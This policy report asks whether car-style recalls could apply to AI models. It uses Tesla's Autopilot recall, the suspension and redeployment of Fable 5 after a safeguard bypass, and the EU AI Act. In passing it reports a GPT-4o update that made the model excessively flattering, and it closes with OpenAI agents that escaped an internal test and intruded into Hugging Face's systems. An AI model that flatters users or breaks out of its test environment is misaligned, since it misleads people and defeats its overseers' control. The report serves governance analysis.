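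Outsiders cannot tell from public crash reports whether the update fixed the problem. Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, found in July that Tesla redacts the software version in its reports to NHTSA, so nobody can use the public file to separate Autopilot crashes from FSD crashes. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their crash descriptions.

Two fatal crashes cannot be counted as evidence for or against the recall remedy unless we know whether Autopilot or FSD was on. In April 2025, a 2024 Model Y left an interstate in Missouri, killing its driver. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla stated that driver assistance was on. Despite the headline, that could mean either system. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described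 a similar report on a 2021 Model Y that crossed a New Jersey highway in August 2026 and killed another driver.

The public reports also lack mileage. In a June 2026 letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to make companies report how many miles they drive and how many vehicles they operate. They noted that NHTSA had described its crash reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare safety records. The agency can still demand mileage in a particular investigation, as it did from Tesla, but the public then depends on the agency to publish what it learns.

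### The end of Autopilot on new cars

In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer on new cars in the United States. According to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*, new Teslas come with only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control. Buyers who want the car to steer itself must subscribe to FSD for $99 a month.

Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026) interpreted the change as an attempt to raise subscription revenue while sales were falling. It also noted that Tesla had long argued that Autopilot made drivers safer, which makes it odd to remove the feature from standard equipment.

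Pressure from California may have contributed to Tesla's decision to drop Autopilot. In December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and gave Tesla 60 days to act. According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its dealer license. Electrek (2026) suggested that dropping Autopilot satisfied the DMV and moved customers toward FSD. But the DMV had objected to the name, and Tesla could have kept the feature under another one, so the ruling doesn't fully explain the decision.

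NHTSA had also criticized the name "Autopilot," but the recall did not change it. A state agency got the company to drop the name by threatening Tesla's license to sell cars. That change applied to new cars, so it did not show whether the remedy works in the two million cars Tesla recalled.

### How other software fixes have fared

Waymo's school-bus recall shows that a software fix can reach every vehicle and still leave the problem unsolved. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis had passed school buses stopped with red lights flashing or a stop arm extended. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025 and reported that it had already updated every affected vehicle by 17 November. But most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after that date, and on 6 November 2026 the agency opened a recall query into the remedy.

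As with Tesla's crashes, the count doesn't show whether the rate of incidents rose or fell, because Waymo may have driven more miles after the update. But Waymo's remedy is easier to judge. It was meant to keep the car stationary near a stopped school bus, so each later violation is evidence that the fix was incomplete or that another fault was causing the same behavior. Tesla's remedy was meant to make human drivers more attentive, which is much harder to observe.

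NHTSA has gone further in examining an update to FSD. It began investigating crashes in sun glare, fog and similar conditions in October 2024, and upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March 2026. Newsday reported that the analysis could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD failed to detect that its cameras had poor visibility or warned the driver too late.

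Tesla began developing an update to this detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. When it later reviewed the nine crashes, it concluded that the update might have affected only three of them. NHTSA had requested this kind of analysis for the emergency-light update in 2021. It is more informative than a before-and-after count because it estimates how the new software would have performed in the same crashes. NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and planned to find out in the new phase of the investigation (NHTSA, 2026).

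NHTSA closed two other Tesla inquiries in 2026 after software updates. One concerned Smart Summon, which lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. Shepardson and Sriram reported for Reuters that NHTSA had found about 100 crashes, all minor and without injuries. Tesla had released updates to improve obstacle detection, but the agency said it took no further action because the incidents were rare and not severe.

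Another NHTSA investigation concerned Teslas that braked unexpectedly. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), Tesla released updates in early 2022, and NHTSA had 300 reports when it opened the investigation that year. It received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. This is better evidence of improvement than the Autopilot counts because the decline continued for years, though owners may have grown used to the problem and stopped reporting it. NHTSA cited both the decline and the low hazard when it closed the case.

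## Could regulators recall a deployed AI model in the same way?

European Union regulators could recall a deployed AI model in the same way, at least in theory. No US agency has power over AI models comparable to NHTSA's power over cars, although in June 2026 the government used export controls to force a deployed model offline. A recall's effect would also depend on who holds copies of the model.

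### Who has used car recalls as a precedent

Few people have used the Autopilot recall in arguments about AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a long law article on halting AI systems, cites recall 23V-838 in only one sentence and a footnote, as an example of regulators acting on software already in use. It notes that every affected car stayed on the road. An essay in Scientific American also cited the recall, but was about driverless vehicles.

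Vehicle recalls in general come up more often than Tesla's. Sutcliffe's *Large language models don't need a pause on research* (April 2023) called for an "immediate product recall" of the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She thought this would be far cheaper than Toyota's recall of 8.1 million cars over sticking gas pedals, because three companies would only have to take some software down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested involuntary recall provisions for AI at a Senate hearing that July, according to *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office.

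Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, makes the fullest case for AI recalls. She wants regulators to be able to recall AI companion bots, which simulate friendship or romance, and cites the recalls of cars, drugs and medical devices. She defines a recall as taking a product off the market until the company redesigns it, and she therefore counts a proposed ban on companion bots for minors as a recall. Sutcliffe uses the word the same way. The Autopilot recall took nothing off the market, so it is a better precedent for making a company correct a product than for making it withdraw one.

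Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who later criticized the Autopilot remedy, told Nyce (2023) in *Why the Tesla Recall Matters* that the February 2023 FSD recall was a test case for how anyone can know that a software fix has worked. She said the problem was "not just cars".

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The closest thing to a compulsory recall of an AI model began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected cybersecurity organizations. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

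Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify flaws in software. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. The company objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow bypass, but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process.

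Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for evaluating AI models, tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

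This looks much like a recall, with a reported fault, a software remedy and an outside test. It was stricter than Tesla's because users lost the product until the fix was ready. But the legal basis was weak. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought Commerce had probably used a rule that lets it impose an export license requirement by letter. He doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export, because the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, never leave the company's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raised the same doubt. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it.

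Verik's *The Recall That Was Issued* (2026), an unsigned editorial, contrasted the order with an NHTSA recall, in which the agency that acts also has the expertise to judge the product. CAISI has the expertise but cannot restrict a model, while the part of Commerce that runs export controls can restrict one but does not specialize in evaluating models.

### Powers to withdraw or correct a model

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service. None of the American AI laws surveyed lets an authority halt a system in operation.

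The EU's AI Act goes furthest in giving regulators this power. Its definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use, so nobody has to return anything. Under Article 20, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if the provider has reason to think it breaks the Act. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a violation must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most, and must act itself if the operator does not. Article 82 lets authorities act even against a high-risk system that complies with the Act, if it still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. NHTSA's power over defects likewise does not require a violation of a standard.

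Article 93 allows the European Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" and make the developer's proposals binding, which could produce a negotiated remedy much like Tesla's. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act explicitly requires authorities to respond to serious incidents only when they involve high-risk systems, and leaves action on models to the Commission's discretion.

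All these articles were originally due to apply by 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, including Article 20, to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those duties apply, an authority using Article 79 has few violations to find. Article 93 is not part of the delay, so it is the most usable recall provision for now. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, of the jurisdictions it studied, only the EU links model assessments to enforceable action.

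In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had trained facial recognition models on users' pictures without proper consent, and a 2021 order gave it 90 days to delete them. A 2024 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models derived from images collected for its facial recognition system. It also banned the company from using such systems in its stores for five years.

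Everalbum misused people's data, so the order against it is little help with a lawfully trained model that behaves dangerously. The Rite Aid case is more relevant because the FTC objected to a system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Both orders rely on the company's sworn statement that it has deleted everything. As Perez notes, an outsider cannot easily confirm the deletion, because a company can copy a model quickly.

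### Defects, reports and data

NHTSA does not have to explain a defect's engineering cause. The same rule would suit AI models, because developers often cannot say why a model fails. NHTSA's low threshold for the number of failures would be harder to apply to AI, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will produce many failures even if each kind is very rare. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model whose safeguards are impossible to bypass.

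A recall law for AI would therefore need a measure of severity. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for bypasses of a model's safeguards. It scores how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. On the first criterion, a bypass scores lower if rival models are equally risky. NHTSA also compared Tesla with its rivals, but to show that Autopilot was unusually weak. A regulator that relied only on comparisons with rivals could never act on a danger that the whole industry shared.

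Requirements to report AI incidents are patchy. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and a voluntary EU code of practice sets out a more structured process for the most capable models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it concerns catastrophic risks and would not cover most everyday harm. The US has no national equivalent for AI models of NHTSA's Standing General Order.

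Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit compiles from published reports. Perez had two language models classify 1,400 of its incidents and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. In about 80 percent of those, nothing stopped the system. He judged that a way to stop it was possible but missing in 632 incidents, and that 506 of these lacked the legal authority rather than the technology. These figures are rough because the database probably misses many problems that companies fixed quietly, and because Perez always counted harmful AI-generated media, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. When the harm was physical or the system acted autonomously, the gap was usually technical.

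Regulators' access to data also differs. EU authorities can demand documents, datasets and, under certain conditions, source code. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, so it cannot send developers compulsory requests like the 17 that NHTSA sent Tesla.

### Who holds the copies

Tesla could count its recalled cars and send software to each of them. Whether an AI developer can do the same depends on how it distributes its model.

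**Hosted models** run on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. Recalling one is easier than recalling a car, because a change to the central service reaches everyone without owners having to install it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours, while Tesla's update took months to roll out. But the developer may know little about its users, which is why an order aimed at foreign nationals also cut off Americans.

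**Embedded models** work inside other companies' products. If the product calls a hosted model, the developer can still change it or cut it off, but may not know who the final users are and would need the other company to notify them. Cloud resellers are a further intermediary. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services, customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait longer. If a partner holds the weights itself, the developer may need its cooperation to change or withdraw the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal for dealing with dangerous models after release, recommended that developers write the right to make such changes into their contracts.

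Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The developer can remove the download and publish a safer version, but it has no list of existing copies and cannot disable them. O'Brien and colleagues excluded these models from their proposal because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable". Someone using a model for cyberattacks would also want to refuse the fix, whereas few drivers want to keep a dangerous fault.

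A regulator could still order websites and cloud companies to stop offering an open-weight model. Perez proposes emergency powers over this kind of infrastructure. Such orders would make the model harder to get and to run at scale, but would not affect copies on private computers.

An open-weight model can also undermine a fix to a hosted one. O'Brien and colleagues imagine attackers using a leaked model to break through another company's filters faster than that company can patch them. In this scenario, the company has to take its own model offline while the leaked one stays in circulation.

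### Disable, limit or leave on

AI developers face the same three choices that Smith described for carmakers.

Tesla left Autopilot on, as it had with FSD in February 2023. At the time, The Star's *If 'self-driving' Teslas are defective, why are regulators letting them stay* (2023) pointed out that drivers could still use the faulty software and that Tesla had no firm deadline for fixing it. Aviation regulators instead grounded the whole Boeing 737 MAX fleet after two crashes, and US rules let each aircraft fly again only after it had received the required corrections.

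Disabling a model is the fastest way to stop a fault, but it can also cause harm. CEPA, a policy institute, criticized the Fable 5 order for giving no warning or transition period and for hurting the cyber defenders who used the model. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a shutdown could break products built on a model and, in some industries, cause deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on them. A company may be much less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses rely on.

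Most of the options in *Deployment corrections* instead limit the model. A developer can block certain users, cap the number of requests, filter outputs, remove tools or forbid risky uses. It can also exempt approved customers, such as emergency services, or move them to an older model. Anthropic's remedy for Fable 5 was a limit of this kind. It sent blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

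A filter leaves the model itself unchanged. Retraining is riskier because the same weights produce all of a model's behavior, so a change meant to improve one thing can make another worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and found that the update had made it excessively flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April, without a regulator's order.

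Restoring an earlier version, as Tesla did during its October 2021 recall, works well if the fault is new and the earlier version was safe. It does not fix a fault that was there from the start, and it also undoes whatever the update had improved.

Checking a fix is difficult for similar reasons. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) observes that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand a slower one, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI models, so a model that passes a test may still fail on a slightly different request. Anthropic's figure of more than 99 percent, for example, applies to one reported technique.

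The developer of a hosted model can also revise a fix after release, as Tesla did, so a regulator would need notice of later changes or the right to keep testing.

### The argument over recall powers

The main argument for recall powers is that testing before release will miss some dangers. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model can also become more dangerous after release, such as when users connect it to new tools. Bernstein adds that a recall power changes companies' behavior even if regulators rarely use it. A company that makes its companion bot less addictive may lose users to its rivals, but a rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage. The Tesla case partly supports her, since Tesla agreed to a recall before NHTSA ordered one. But its remedy was modest, so the threat of an order may get a company to act but not to do enough.

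Opponents worry that governments would use the power too readily. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need patching, and that this is not a national security crisis. Anthropic warned that the standard applied to Fable 5 would essentially halt new releases across the industry. These are good objections to shutting a model down over any flaw, but weaker ones to a power to require corrections, which is how NHTSA usually deals with faulty software.

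Political abuse is a more serious worry. Rozenshtein noted that the Fable 5 order came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes safeguards under which Commerce would publish its criteria and could restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. According to the same piece, companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can lead to a restriction. Requiring them to report, as NHTSA does for crashes, would reduce that problem.

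Another objection is that recalls come too late. Cummings would prefer regulators to approve anything containing AI before its release, and Bernstein wants approval for new companion bots and recalls for those already in use. But regulators do not have to wait for injuries. NHTSA can act on a known software hazard before anyone crashes, and the government acted on Fable 5 although Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass. The bigger problem is that recalls can be slow. The Autopilot investigation took 28 months to produce one, and Perez thinks agencies and courts are least able to handle a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act.

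Some dangerous systems would also fall outside a recall law because nobody has released them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Representative Ted Lieu responded by proposing an AI kill switch law, according to his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. But as DW noted, a kill switch required only in products released to the public would not have stopped a model still in testing.
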